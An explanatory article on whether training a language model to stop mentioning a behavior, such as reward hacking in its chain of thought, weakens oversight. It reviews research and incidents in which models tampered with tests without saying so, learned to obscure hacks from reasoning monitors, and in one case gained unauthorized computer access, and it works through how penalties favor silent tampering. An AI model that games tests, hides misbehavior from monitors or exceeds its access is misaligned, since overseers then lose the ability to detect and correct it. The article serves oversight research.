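# Does removing an AI model's ability to report a behavior weaken oversight of it?

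## What it means to remove a report and leave the behavior

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, sometimes write about what they are doing. These self-reports can be answers to questions, remarks in the reasoning a model writes before its answer, or separate confessions afterwards. People who oversee models for unwanted behavior rely on self-reports because actions alone are often hard to judge. Developers can train a model to stop making a particular report. Whether that weakens oversight depends largely on what happens to the behavior, which may continue unchanged.

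In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues gave models coding tasks that no program could complete, for instance because the required running time was unachievable. If the automatic tests passed anyway, the model must have tampered with them. Researchers call getting the score without doing the task reward hacking. In one transcript, the model wrote in its reasoning that it could replace the clock the test relied on, and called this "arguably cheating". In another, the model tampered with the tests without writing anything like this in its reasoning, and told the user that it had made the fix.

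The same team, at OpenAI, then altered a training run for a model the size of the company's o4-mini. The model now lost reward when its reasoning mentioned any of three topics, including reward hacking, but the added penalty did not apply to reward hacking itself. A second model that checked the first one's output for misbehavior then became slightly worse at detecting it on the impossible coding tasks, and no worse on the other twelve evaluations. The team suspects the effect was small because the three topics seldom came up in training.

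### How a model computes, and what training changes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a series of layers, each of which uses weights to compute new numbers from the previous ones. Weights are numbers set during training that stay fixed while the model is in use. The model uses the last layer's numbers to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. The numbers each layer produces are called its activations, and they vary with the text.

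*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that one layer's activations form a vector, a point in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has neurons. A direction in that space is a line along which some property varies, such as how formal the text is or whether the code is a trick. To find how far an activation vector *a* lies along a direction *v* of length 1, one multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the products, written *a · v*. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) credits a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues with popularizing the idea that networks represent features of their input as directions. This idea probably doesn't hold for everything a model represents. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and adds that researchers have to search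 for the directions because they need not line up with individual neurons.

One way to search is with a probe, a small classifier trained on activations from cases where researchers already know the answer, such as runs with and without tampering. A linear probe learns a direction *w* and a constant *b*, and gives activations *a* a high score when *w · a + b* is large. Because it takes activations as input, it can detect information that the model's text leaves out. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes 20 fine-tuned models covering five hidden concepts. Linear probes reliably identified the concept from activations averaged over the model's reply, even though a more direct method, which converts activations into the model's own vocabulary, did not always reveal it. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but finding out whether the model uses it requires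 an intervention.

In fine-tuning, developers train a finished model on further examples, adjusting its weights so that it becomes more likely to produce similar text. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training uses only those scores to adjust the weights so that high-scoring attempts become more likely.

Suppose a model earns 1 point for passing the tests and loses half a point for mentioning tampering. On an impossible task, an honest attempt earns 0, tampering and mentioning it earns 0.5, and tampering silently earns 1. Training will favor silent tampering if the model ever tries it. If the penalty is instead a full point for the tampering itself, tampering earns nothing whether or not the model mentions it. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports an experiment with this second kind of penalty on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model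 that earlier training had left prone to hacking. A flat penalty for each detected hack brought the hacking rate below 20% and preserved performance on the real task. But the developer needs a way to detect the hack that does not depend on the model mentioning it.

### Behavior, representation and report

The behavior, the representation and the report can therefore change separately. The behavior is what the model does, in this case tampering with tests. The representation is what produces the behavior inside the model, including the activations that encode the loophole and the weights that turn them into action. The report is what the model says about the behavior.

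A model's reports can fail to match its behavior even when nobody is trying to suppress the reports. A replication study, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, included a KL penalty in reinforcement learning, which discourages a model from drifting too far from the original model's way of writing. The models still learned to hack, but their reasoning described actually solving the problem. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) calls cases like this, where plausible but fabricated reasoning masks the exploit, implicit reward hacking, and uses explicit reward hacking for cases where the exploit is visible in the output.

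An expression-level intervention targets what the model says about a behavior, whatever happens to the cause. Examples include the penalty on mentions of reward hacking and a filter that deletes such mentions from the reasoning before anyone reads it. A representation-level intervention targets the activations or weights that produce the behavior. Examples include directional ablation, which removes the component of the activations along one direction, and, at least in intent, unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. The kind of intervention depends on its target rather than on whether it changes weights, since nearly all training does. An intervention can also miss its target. A penalty on words might discourage the act too, and an edit to a direction might stop the model from reporting the act while the act continues through another mechanism.

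The table lists every combination that can remain after an intervention. "Probe" means a probe that worked on the model before the intervention, and "text" means all the model's self-reports.

| Behavior | Representation | Report | What an overseer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | Kept | Text discloses the behavior, the probe responds, and actions confirm it. The intervention has plainly failed. |
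| Kept | Kept | Gone | Text looks clean. The probe still responds, and a close look at the actions may reveal the behavior. |
| Kept | Gone | Kept | Text discloses the behavior but the probe is quiet. The model now produces the behavior some other way. |
| Kept | Gone | Gone | Text looks clean and the probe is quiet. Only actions and their consequences can reveal the behavior. |
| Gone | Kept | Kept | Text still brings up the behavior, perhaps to reject it, and the probe responds. Both can raise false alarms. |
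| Gone | Kept | Gone | Text and actions look clean, but the probe responds. The behavior may return under other prompts or after more training. |
| Gone | Gone | Kept | The model confesses to something it no longer does. |
| Gone | Gone | Gone | Text, probe and actions are all clean. The intervention has removed the behavior and its cause. |

Four of the eight rows look the same to someone who reads only the text, and in two of those four the behavior is still going on. A probe helps with one of the two. In the other, the original representation is also gone, so the overseer has to observe the behavior as it happens or train a new probe, which requires known examples of the behavior.

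"Kept" and "gone" are also simplifications. A behavior can become rarer without stopping, and a probe can stop detecting a representation that has moved but still exists.

### Where reports appear and who uses them

A report channel is a place where a model's self-report can appear. The simplest is an answer to a direct question. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes fine-tuning models to report honestly through this channel. The training data contains 385 factual questions, each appearing once with a correct answer and once with a false one. Each answer is followed by a question about whether it was true, and then by an honest reply. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, instead attach a small trained add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own hidden behavior. The add-on detected all seven behaviors they had implanted.

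Written reasoning, or chain of thought, is a second channel. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) compares it to a model showing its working, with the main reservation that it doesn't always reflect the model's thinking. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), with contributors from several AI developers and research institutes, recommends reading it for signs of intended misbehavior but acknowledges that some misbehavior will go undetected. Reading the reasoning seems least dependable when the misbehavior takes little thought. Guan and colleagues found genuine cases of missed misbehavior in tasks with missing information or broken tools, where the model only had to lie about having finished. The remaining channel is a confession, a separate statement that developers train the model to give about its own conduct.

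Overseers use these channels for different jobs. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, in *Loss of Oversight*, a report from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) that draws on 25 expert interviews, distinguish three:

- **Auditing** examines a model before release. Auditors have time and access, so they can question the model directly, ask for confessions, read its reasoning on test tasks and probe its activations.
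- **Monitoring** follows a model in use or in training. It relies mostly on reasoning and actions, because these arise anyway as the model works. Typically one AI model reviews another's, as UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains. Confessions can be added at the end of a task.
- **Incident investigation** works backwards from something that went wrong. It needs saved logs of reasoning and actions. Investigators can also question the model, but a model that reads its old transcript and explains it is producing new text, which may not match what went on the first time.

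None of the three has to rely on reports alone. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists activations, external actions and messages between AI systems alongside the chain of thought as places to look. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal system that uses activation probes first, then a model-based reviewer and an investigative agent, and finally automated investigation and a human response. But in Guan and colleagues' evaluations, monitors that read only the chain of thought did much better than monitors that read only actions and final answers. Taylor, summarizing the AISI report, calls the chain of thought the most informative signal at present and says white-box methods, which look inside the model, are not yet mature enough to replace it. He adds that a behavior is usually much harder to catch when the model has no awareness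 of it, in which case there was never a report to suppress. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues have since found, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that many of the properties that let overseers catch misbehavior are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

### What a report is worth, and what silence is worth

How much should an overseer's opinion move on reading a report? The standard measure is a likelihood ratio:

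P(report | behavior) / P(report | no behavior)

The top is the probability of a report when the behavior is present, and the bottom is its probability when the behavior is absent. Multiplying the prior odds of the behavior by this ratio gives the odds after reading the report. A ratio of 1 means that the report carries no information. Silence has a ratio of its own:

P(silence | behavior) / P(silence | no behavior) = (1 − P(report | behavior)) / (1 − P(report | no behavior))

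Silence is reassuring only if this second ratio is well below 1, which requires that the model would probably have reported the behavior if it had been there. "Silence" here includes falsely claiming to have worked honestly.

Suppose a model attempts 1,000 coding tasks and tampers with the tests in 100 of them. At first, its reasoning mentions tampering in 90 of those 100 runs and in 9 of the 900 honest runs, where it considers tampering but decides against it. Developers then penalize these mentions, and the model learns not to mention tampering but still tampers at the same rate.

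| | Mention, before | Silence, before | Mention, after | Silence, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tampering runs | 90 | 10 | 1 | 99 |
| 900 honest runs | 9 | 891 | 9 | 891 |

Before the training, a mention has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.01 = 90 and raises the probability of tampering from 10% to about 91%. Silence has a ratio of 0.10 / 0.99 ≈ 0.1 and lowers the probability to about 1%. After the training, both ratios equal 1. Tampering occurs in 99 of the 990 silent runs, or 10%, which is the same probability the overseer would have assigned without reading anything.

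The total number of mentions has dropped from 99 to 10. Eliminating the tampering would give the same total, because 1,000 honest runs, each with a 1% chance of a mention, would also produce 10, so the total doesn't show whether the tampering has stopped. An overseer who doesn't know about the penalty and still treats silence as strong evidence of honesty will estimate the risk of tampering in a silent run at 1% when it is really 10%.

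A mention of tampering can remain reliable even when silence is uninformative. Suppose honest runs never mentioned tampering and 1 tampering run in 100 still did. A mention would then be conclusive, but silence would be 0.99 times as likely in a tampering run as in an honest one, so it would be almost no evidence that a run was honest. A developer could truthfully say that the remaining reports are reliable, and an overseer would learn very little from that about the runs without one.

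Guan and colleagues measure monitorability with the same quantities, multiplying a monitor's true positive rate (the share of bad runs it flags) by its true negative rate (the share of good runs it passes). If the monitor flags every mention, the invented model's score falls from 0.90 × 0.99, or about 0.89, to about 0.01. Like the likelihood ratios, this score does not change just because the behavior becomes more or less common, which matters when comparing a model before and after training. The score does depend on the monitor. Guan and colleagues give the example of a faithful account in French, which is no use to a monitor that cannot understand French.

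Real training can have a milder effect than the invented penalty. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), analyzes a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the reasoning text. Hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the pressure, mentions stayed roughly constant. Assuming that honest runs almost never mention hacking, the likelihood ratio for silence rose from about 0.11 to about 0.36, so silence cut the odds of a hack about ninefold at the start of training and less than threefold by the end.

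## Three views of what is lost

In Google's small training run, silence about hacking became weaker evidence of honest work, though it was still worth something. Researchers disagree about how much a loss like that matters. Some hold the evidence view, that suppressing reports weakens oversight because it removes evidence faster than it removes behavior. Skeptics reply that little is lost, because self-reports were weak evidence to begin with and overseers should rely on a model's actions and internals. On the depth view, the result depends on whether the intervention reached the cause of the behavior. If it did, there is nothing left to report. Several people accept parts of more than one view.

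### The evidence view

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that penalizing a model's reasoning text makes that text less useful for oversight. Reasoning models write at length before they answer. Reinforcement learning rewards the final result, and shapes the reasoning only to the extent that it helps reach that result. Answers are under pressure to look helpful and harmless, but the reasoning largely escapes that pressure, so it can contain things that training punishes in an answer, such as an intention to misbehave. A penalty on the reasoning text puts it under the same pressure.

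The design of the models is another reason to expect their written reasoning to be informative. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading language models, information from later layers can reach earlier ones only through the text, so a model that needs a late layer's result early in its next step has to write something down and read it back. A long enough chain of steps must therefore pass through the written reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think many of the worst harms, such as sabotage or a model secretly copying its own weights to another computer, probably require reasoning this long. They leave open whether all of them do, and they accept that a model could write harmless-looking reasoning while the incriminating part stays in its activations.

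On easier tasks, a model may think aloud out of habit rather than need. Under suppression, it can drop the habit without performing worse, but a model that needs to write out its reasoning must disguise it or lose the ability to do the task. If the evidence view is right, penalties should weaken oversight most where the model mentioned its misbehavior out of habit. Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much of the success of monitoring so far depends on habit and how much on need.

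The paper also describes ways to suppress reports by accident. Training a model's final answers to score well with a grader can change its reasoning too, because some of the same weights produce both. If the people who rate answers can see the reasoning, their preferences about it can affect the reward. Even a developer who reads the reasoning only to find and close loopholes in training tasks puts some pressure on it over successive training runs, because hacks mentioned in the reasoning get fixed while others survive. Showing the reasoning to the public might help outsiders spot problems, but it could also push developers to make the text look safe. The paper makes no recommendation on whether to publish it.

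Taylor and colleagues extend the worry beyond written reasoning to other sources of evidence, including memory and training for honesty. By UK AISI's count, the report describes more than twenty ways oversight could degrade. UK AISI also warns that some of the loss could go unnoticed because developers don't routinely track many of the properties involved. One recommendation in Taylor's summary follows directly from the evidence view, which is that developers should keep the most informative and fragile sources out of training and choose sources that are unlikely to fail for the same reasons as the ones they do train against.

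Taylor says, speaking for himself and not the institute, that models unaware of their own unwanted behavior are usually much harder to catch. His examples are isolated backdoors, which are behaviors set off by a particular trigger, and the institute's most difficult test models for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. The difficulty of overseeing such models gives some idea of how much suppression might weaken oversight, but the comparison is rough. A backdoor that is rarely triggered would be hard to find even if the model knew about it, and a model that has merely learned not to mention something may still be aware of it.

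In *Suspicious Minds*, Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter (2026) hold that AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that gains in capability must not make AI systems impossible for people to scrutinize. They open with the incident in which OpenAI's internal agents spent several days gaining unauthorized access to computers at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

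### The skeptical view

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, deny that written reasoning has a dependable meaning for readers. They accept that producing the text improves a model's answers, but dispute that it does so by being a sound derivation of them.

Their best evidence comes from transformers trained on mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a record of how a standard search algorithm called A* explored it, and the path the algorithm found. Because A* follows fixed rules, the researchers could check whether the search record a model wrote was valid and led to its path. Valid records and correct paths were only loosely correlated, especially on mazes unlike those in training. The researchers then trained more models on records swapped between mazes, so that a record no longer described its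 maze. Accuracy remained high when all the records were swapped and dipped only when swapped and correct records were mixed, which suggests that the records' consistency mattered more than their meaning.

The group also studied people who could not check a model's answers themselves. Seeing the model's reasoning, or a summary of it, made them trust its answers more, whether or not the answers were correct. Kambhampati and colleagues conclude that trust should come from verifying the solution. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) applies the same doubt to safety, calling it "unwise to depend on the intermediate tokens" for monitoring in critical settings until there is more than circumstantial evidence that they correspond to the model's internal computation.

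But monitoring can work even when the reasoning isn't a sound derivation, as long as the model is more likely to mention tampering when it tampers than when it doesn't. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that evidence of successful monitoring should be kept separate from evidence of faithfulness, meaning that the reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. In one of its case studies, a monitor could detect a behavior from the text although the researchers could not trace the behavior to a compact site inside the model. The maze results therefore don't show that monitoring fails. Successful monitoring on one kind of task also doesn't show that the reasoning is faithful, or that monitoring will work on another kind.

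Some people also doubt the value of asking models directly. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) asked eight models whether their internal computation had just changed. None beat chance, although simple probes on two of them could often detect the change. If a model's activations contain information that its answers lack, an overseer would do better to read the activations.

The other alternative is to monitor the model's actions. Kambhampati and colleagues do not extend their doubts to tool calls, the commands an AI agent sends to other software, because those must mean something outside the model. An overseer can also act on them. UK AISI describes control protocols that block suspicious outputs, roll them back, or have the model try again. The experts it interviewed disagree about whether this would be enough to prevent harm. Taylor, summarizing the report, calls monitoring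 of actions a floor, useful where a harmful act is obviously incriminating but insufficient alone.

### Good reasons to restrict a report

Skeptics can add that some reports, such as false alarms, do harm. Ferrara points out that a model that always reports a problem will catch every real case but provide no information, because it also reports one when nothing is wrong. Even a fairly accurate model can overwhelm its reviewers when misbehavior is rare. Suppose a model performs a million tasks a day and misbehaves in 100 of them. It reports 90 of these and wrongly reports misbehavior in 1% of the other tasks. Reviewers then receive about 10,000 reports a day, of which fewer than 1 in 100 is genuine. The likelihood ratio is 90, the same as in the earlier example with 1,000 coding tasks, but the misbehavior is a thousand times rarer.

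Here a developer has good reason to make the model report less readily. Penalizing all reports would be a crude way to do this, because it would also penalize the 90 true ones. False alarms may also take little effort to handle. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* notes that even a monitor with many false positives can be useful if the response to a flag is just to have the model try again.

Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, wants AI systems that do not claim "to have experiences, feelings or emotions", in a passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog. He fears that people will come to believe AI systems are conscious and campaign for their rights. A developer who shares this worry can restrict such claims without hiding any particular misdeed. An auditor could check a model's claim to have tampered with a test against a log of its actions, but could not check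 a claim to feel jealousy that way. Restricting claims about feelings could still weaken oversight indirectly, because the model might learn a more general reluctance to describe its own states, including the ones an auditor wants to ask about.

Written reasoning can also contain dangerous information. In an example from *TRACE* (2026), Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was asked about evading drug detection. It refused in its final answer, but it had already outlined detailed methods in its reasoning, so anyone who could read the reasoning had access to the information the refusal was supposed to withhold. *HarmThoughts* (2026) attributes such cases to the weaker safety constraints on reasoning text.

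That is a reason to hide the text from users, which doesn't require training the model to stop writing it. Kambhampati and colleagues observe that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already withhold their models' raw reasoning from users, though the reason given is commercial secrecy. A developer can do the same for safety and still let its own monitors read everything. This isn't possible with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, so in that case safety and oversight do conflict.

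### The depth view

On one view, an overseer loses nothing when a model stops reporting a behavior it no longer engages in. If a developer removes the cause of test tampering, the model's silence about tampering is accurate. The problem with penalizing mentions of tampering, on this view, is that the penalty targets the reports rather than the cause. The remedy is to intervene on the model's representations or change the data from which it learned the behavior.

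The argument is most persuasive for dangerous knowledge. A model trained to refuse questions about a weapon still has the knowledge, and anyone who finds a prompt that gets around the refusal can extract it. Removing the knowledge prevents this. Filtering the training data would be the cleanest method, since the model never learns the material, but it is difficult. Developers have to find the relevant documents in an enormous collection, and dangerous abilities can arise from combinations of documents that are harmless individually. For conduct such as reward hacking, filtering may not be enough even in principle, because a model can discover a hack through its own attempts during reinforcement learning.

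Supporters of the evidence view grant part of this. Korbak and colleagues think it plausible, though far from clear, that some forms of process supervision, which rewards or penalizes the reasoning steps themselves, could make models substantially safer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* says developers might reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability if such training greatly improved a model. It warns that protecting written reasoning unconditionally could rule out useful safety methods.

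It is hard to know that the cause is gone, because networks can compensate for damage. Ferrara cites the "Hydra effect", in which a model makes up for a removed component elsewhere in its computation. A probe that detects nothing therefore doesn't prove that the cause is gone. The developer needs evidence that the intervention did not itself alter, and a report that nobody has trained against is one of the few candidates. So applying the depth view requires some of the evidence that supporters of the evidence view want to protect.

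### Where the views part

A little arithmetic connects the three positions. Let *p* be the share of runs in which the model misbehaves, and *q* the probability that it reports the misbehavior when it occurs. The share of runs with unreported misbehavior is *p*(1 − *q*). Write *p′* and *q′* for the same quantities after an intervention. Unreported misbehavior becomes rarer only if

*p′* / *p* < (1 − *q*) / (1 − *q′*)

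The earlier model tampered in 100 of 1,000 tasks and mentioned it in 90 of those runs, leaving 10 unreported cases. If a penalty halves the tampering but also reduces the chance of a mention to 1%, about 50 runs will contain unreported tampering, five times as many as before. To keep unreported cases from rising, the penalty would have to cut tampering by about 90%. If the model had originally mentioned only 10 of its 100 tampering runs, a cut of about 9% would be enough.

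In these terms, proponents of the evidence view expect *q* to start high and *p* to fall too little. Skeptics expect *q* to be low, or expect false reports to be so common that a high *q* doesn't help. Proponents of the depth view look for interventions that bring *p′* close to zero, at which point *q′* hardly matters.

The ratio *p′*/*p* measures how much of the behavior continues once the report is gone, and results from experiments with penalized reasoning differ on it. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* notes that models can learn to hide problematic reasoning while keeping the behavior, but describes earlier results on the damage to monitoring as inconsistent. The evidence view would be undermined if penalties on mentions regularly reduced the behavior by as much as they reduced the mentions, and the behavior did not return under new prompts and further training.

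Removing a model's ability to report a behavior can also reduce the behavior if reporting helps cause it. For example, if a model has to write out a plan in order to carry it out, preventing the writing prevents the act. The sequences in *HarmThoughts* are consistent with this idea. Under prompts designed to get around safety training, models may suppress an initial refusal in their reasoning, rationalize helping, and then break the harmful task into steps. These sequences don't show whether the later steps depend on the earlier sentences, but researchers can test this by editing the reasoning and checking whether the action changes. Suppressing a confession written after the task offers no such benefit, because the confession can't have caused what it describes.

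Skeptics doubt that the reports were informative. A self-report that beats outside observers would count against their view, and one experiment comes close. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) adds an "observer" role to the model Qwen3.6-27B. The observer uses the same weights as the assistant and answers questions about it. The researchers trained the observer by rewarding answers that matched what the assistant did. They scored each method by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen good one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

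| Method | Mean AUROC on five evaluations |
|---|---|
| Trained observer | 0.907 |
| Outside model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle, a model trained to describe another's activations | 0.796 |
| Asking the assistant a follow-up question, without special training | 0.776 |

Two larger outside models, trained on the same data as the observer, reached only 0.684 and 0.647, so the observer seems to gain something from sharing the assistant's weights. Other results favor the skeptics. Asking the assistant directly (bottom row) worked worse than having another model read the transcript, and the observer lost most of its lead when each method reasoned before giving a verdict. The assistant's transcripts also contained no written reasoning, so the experiment doesn't compare the observer with a monitor that reads the chain of thought. The observer is still the model describing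 its own conduct, though a skeptic might call it a probe that answers in sentences. A developer who trained models never to describe their own conduct would give up this option.

On the depth view, deeper edits remove the cause of a behavior. This view would be undermined if the behavior came back after brief retraining, much faster than a model could learn it from nothing, or if it continued by another route that the original probe didn't detect. Many unlearning methods already fail the retraining test. Defenders could argue that better methods would pass, but each failure makes it riskier to give up reports in reliance on an edit that may only look deep.

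The loss matters less if auditors can recover the report or do without it. Suppose a monitor of actions catches 95% of tampering, and catches reported and unreported cases equally well. Without the monitor, tampering goes undetected in 10 runs before the penalty and about 50 after it. With the monitor, those numbers fall to about 0.5 and 2.5. The penalty still increases undetected tampering fivefold, but the total is much smaller. The monitor helps far less if it tends to miss the same cases that the model leaves unreported.

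Auditors may be able to recover what is lost, because a suppressed model can remain aware of what it does. Taylor thinks auditors can usually find hidden goals that a model is aware of, for instance by examining its internals or by writing the opening words of its reply and letting it continue. If they could do this as reliably after suppression as before, the evidence view would hardly apply to auditing. It would apply more to monitoring, where an overseer has to judge each run as it happens and can't question the model at length.

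## Whether the behavior continues when a model is penalized for mentioning it

Models under strong pressure to stop mentioning a shortcut have kept using it without mentioning it. Lighter pressure, including several accidental cases in the training of commercial models, has had little or no detectable effect. The result depends largely on how much reward an unmentioned shortcut earns and how much the model has to write to take it.

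### How a penalty teaches silence

Group Relative Policy Optimization, a common form of reinforcement learning, compares several attempts at the same task. Training makes an attempt more likely if its reward was above the group's average, and less likely if it was below. The table shows eight hypothetical attempts at the impossible coding task described earlier, where passing the tests earns 1 point and mentioning tampering loses half a point. It also shows the results with a larger penalty.

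| Attempts | Reward, penalty of 0.5 | Against average | Reward, penalty of 1.5 | Against average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 tamper and mention it | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| 1 tampers silently | 1 | +0.5 | 1 | +1.25 |
| 1 admits failure | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.25 |

The smaller penalty pushes the model away from honesty, because the honest attempt has the lowest reward in the group. Tripling the penalty makes honesty better than tampering with a mention, but silent tampering still gets a push five times as strong. However large the penalty on mentions, silent tampering keeps its advantage because it never incurs the penalty. Honest work also earns the full point, but only when it succeeds. A model that solves a task 40% of the time averages 0.4 for honest work and 1 for silent tampering.

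Learning to leave out or reword the mention is usually also easier than learning to give up the shortcut, which means solving a harder problem or getting a lower reward.

Two things can slow this down. First, if all eight attempts tamper and mention it, they earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing from that group. Second, if the model needs to write out its plan, its silent attempts will fail the tests more often. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, guesses in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that training against the chain of thought (CoT) mostly changes a model's tendency to write down thoughts it doesn't need to, and does less to improve its ability to think without writing.

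### Experiments that applied the pressure on purpose

In an early demonstration, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model against a monitor that read its reasoning (*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, 2025). *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Turpin, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the finding that, under enough of this pressure, models learn to obscure their reward hacking instead of giving it up.

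In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on short programming problems to pass the tests it could see while evading a monitor that read its reasoning. Hidden tests showed which solutions really worked. In the version they chose to study, 86.3% of solutions were hacks and 11.2% were correct. The monitor caught 1.4% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 2.9% of the other solutions.

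This model's reasoning looked clean in 98.6% of hacks and 97.1% of honest attempts, a likelihood ratio of 1.02, so clean-looking reasoning gave almost no evidence of whether the model had hacked. A flag was weak evidence of honesty, because honest attempts were flagged slightly more often than hacks. But Anwar and colleagues picked this version because it hacked often and hid it, so the figures show how badly monitoring can suffer rather than how badly it usually does. In Guan and colleagues' experiment on a model the size of o4-mini, where the penalized topics seldom came up, monitoring became only slightly worse.

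### What fell in Google's run

Google's small training run lies between these cases. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe it as an accident in which a penalty meant for shortcuts also applied to the reasoning text. They give it as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

The 61% drop quoted earlier is in how often hacking-related terms appeared, and the rise from 11.2% to 36.4% is in the share of hacks that went unmentioned, so neither figure counts hacks. The closest measure is how often solutions had features associated with hacking. These became 26% more common, so there is no sign that the total number of hacks fell. If hacks also rose by 26%, there would have been 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would have roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 46, while mentioned hacks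 would have fallen from about 89 to 80.

On that assumption, the number of hacks the model admitted fell by only a tenth, although its use of hacking-related terms fell by 61%. The model may have described its hacks more briefly or in other words, or stopped discussing hacks that it considered but did not use. A monitor that searches for keywords would then have been weakened more than one that judges the meaning of the reasoning.

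Mentions stayed roughly constant in the comparison run, where the grader could not see the reasoning, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. It is less clear that the penalty caused any of the extra hacking, because reinforcement learning can teach hacking without a penalty. But the penalty did not prevent the extra hacking. Given the drop in mentions, hacking would have had to fall by about 69% to keep unmentioned hacks from rising.

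At the end of the run, the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks, so monitoring had not stopped working. The run was small, though, and a longer one might have lowered that share further.

### Accidents in released models

OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that graders had seen the reasoning of models the companies later released. This is weaker pressure than a deliberate penalty, because the reasoning may not affect the grader's score. But if the grader gives lower scores to attempts whose reasoning looks bad, the effect is the same.

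OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* lists the models whose reasoning was accidentally graded during reinforcement learning: GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3 mini and GPT-5.4 mini. OpenAI had a policy against grading reasoning, partly because of its earlier experiments, and discovered the breaches when it built an automated system to look for them. It found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

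Redwood Research examined this evidence at OpenAI's invitation, in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of trajectories (complete attempts at a task). OpenAI found that seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on graders' scores. The models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant through the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, but not of GPT-5.4 Thinking, and the monitorability score was again unaffected. In separate experiments, OpenAI deliberately put pressure on reasoning, nearly always on more samples than the accidents had affected, and the properties it examined did not change substantially.

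The reviewer wrote that this removed about 80% of the extra concern he would have had about deploying the models. His remaining concern is about what the measurements could miss. Graders that see the reasoning might give different scores 1% of the time without the comparison revealing it. If the training run used ten trillion tokens, as he guesses, 1% of the affected 1.5% would be 1.5 billion tokens, possibly more training than in almost any published experiment on how quickly monitorability degrades.

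Training could also suppress a rare kind of report without changing the model's average monitorability score. Suppose the model mentions a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader penalizes only those, which would be about 15 in every million trajectories overall. (The review's figure is ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) The model could learn to leave out that one subject while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same. OpenAI staff told the reviewer that they thought this unlikely. He put the chance that the training had suppressed mentions of misaligned goals or something similarly concerning at perhaps 3%.

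Even then, he expected the reasoning to reveal most attempts at a damaging action. The main loss would be of early evidence that the model had bad goals. Such evidence matters more to an auditor, who wants to know what a model is inclined to do, than to a monitor checking what it is doing now.

Anthropic's accident affected a larger share of training. Redwood Research reports that a technical error exposed the reasoning to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and that the same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic had also exposed the reasoning of an older model, Opus 4, apparently because it had not decided whether avoiding this was a priority.

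The 8% error would have been easy to find. Redwood Research suggests that someone could have checked exactly what the reward function received in 100 random samples, with about a 1 in 4,000 chance of missing the error. That check would almost certainly have missed the smaller error. An automated check could change only the reasoning and test whether the reward changes. Redwood's post also praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of training, but OpenAI later found through a scan that it had not fully done so.

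### Silence without any penalty on the reasoning

Even if a developer never grades a model's reasoning, training can teach the model not to mention a behavior there, because the same model writes both the reasoning and the graded output. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) credits this finding to Drori and colleagues (2025). If training penalizes final answers that admit to tampering, the model may stop admitting it in its reasoning too. Anwar and colleagues also cite Hadida and colleagues (2026), who found that obfuscation learned from output supervision can carry over to tasks the model did not see in training.

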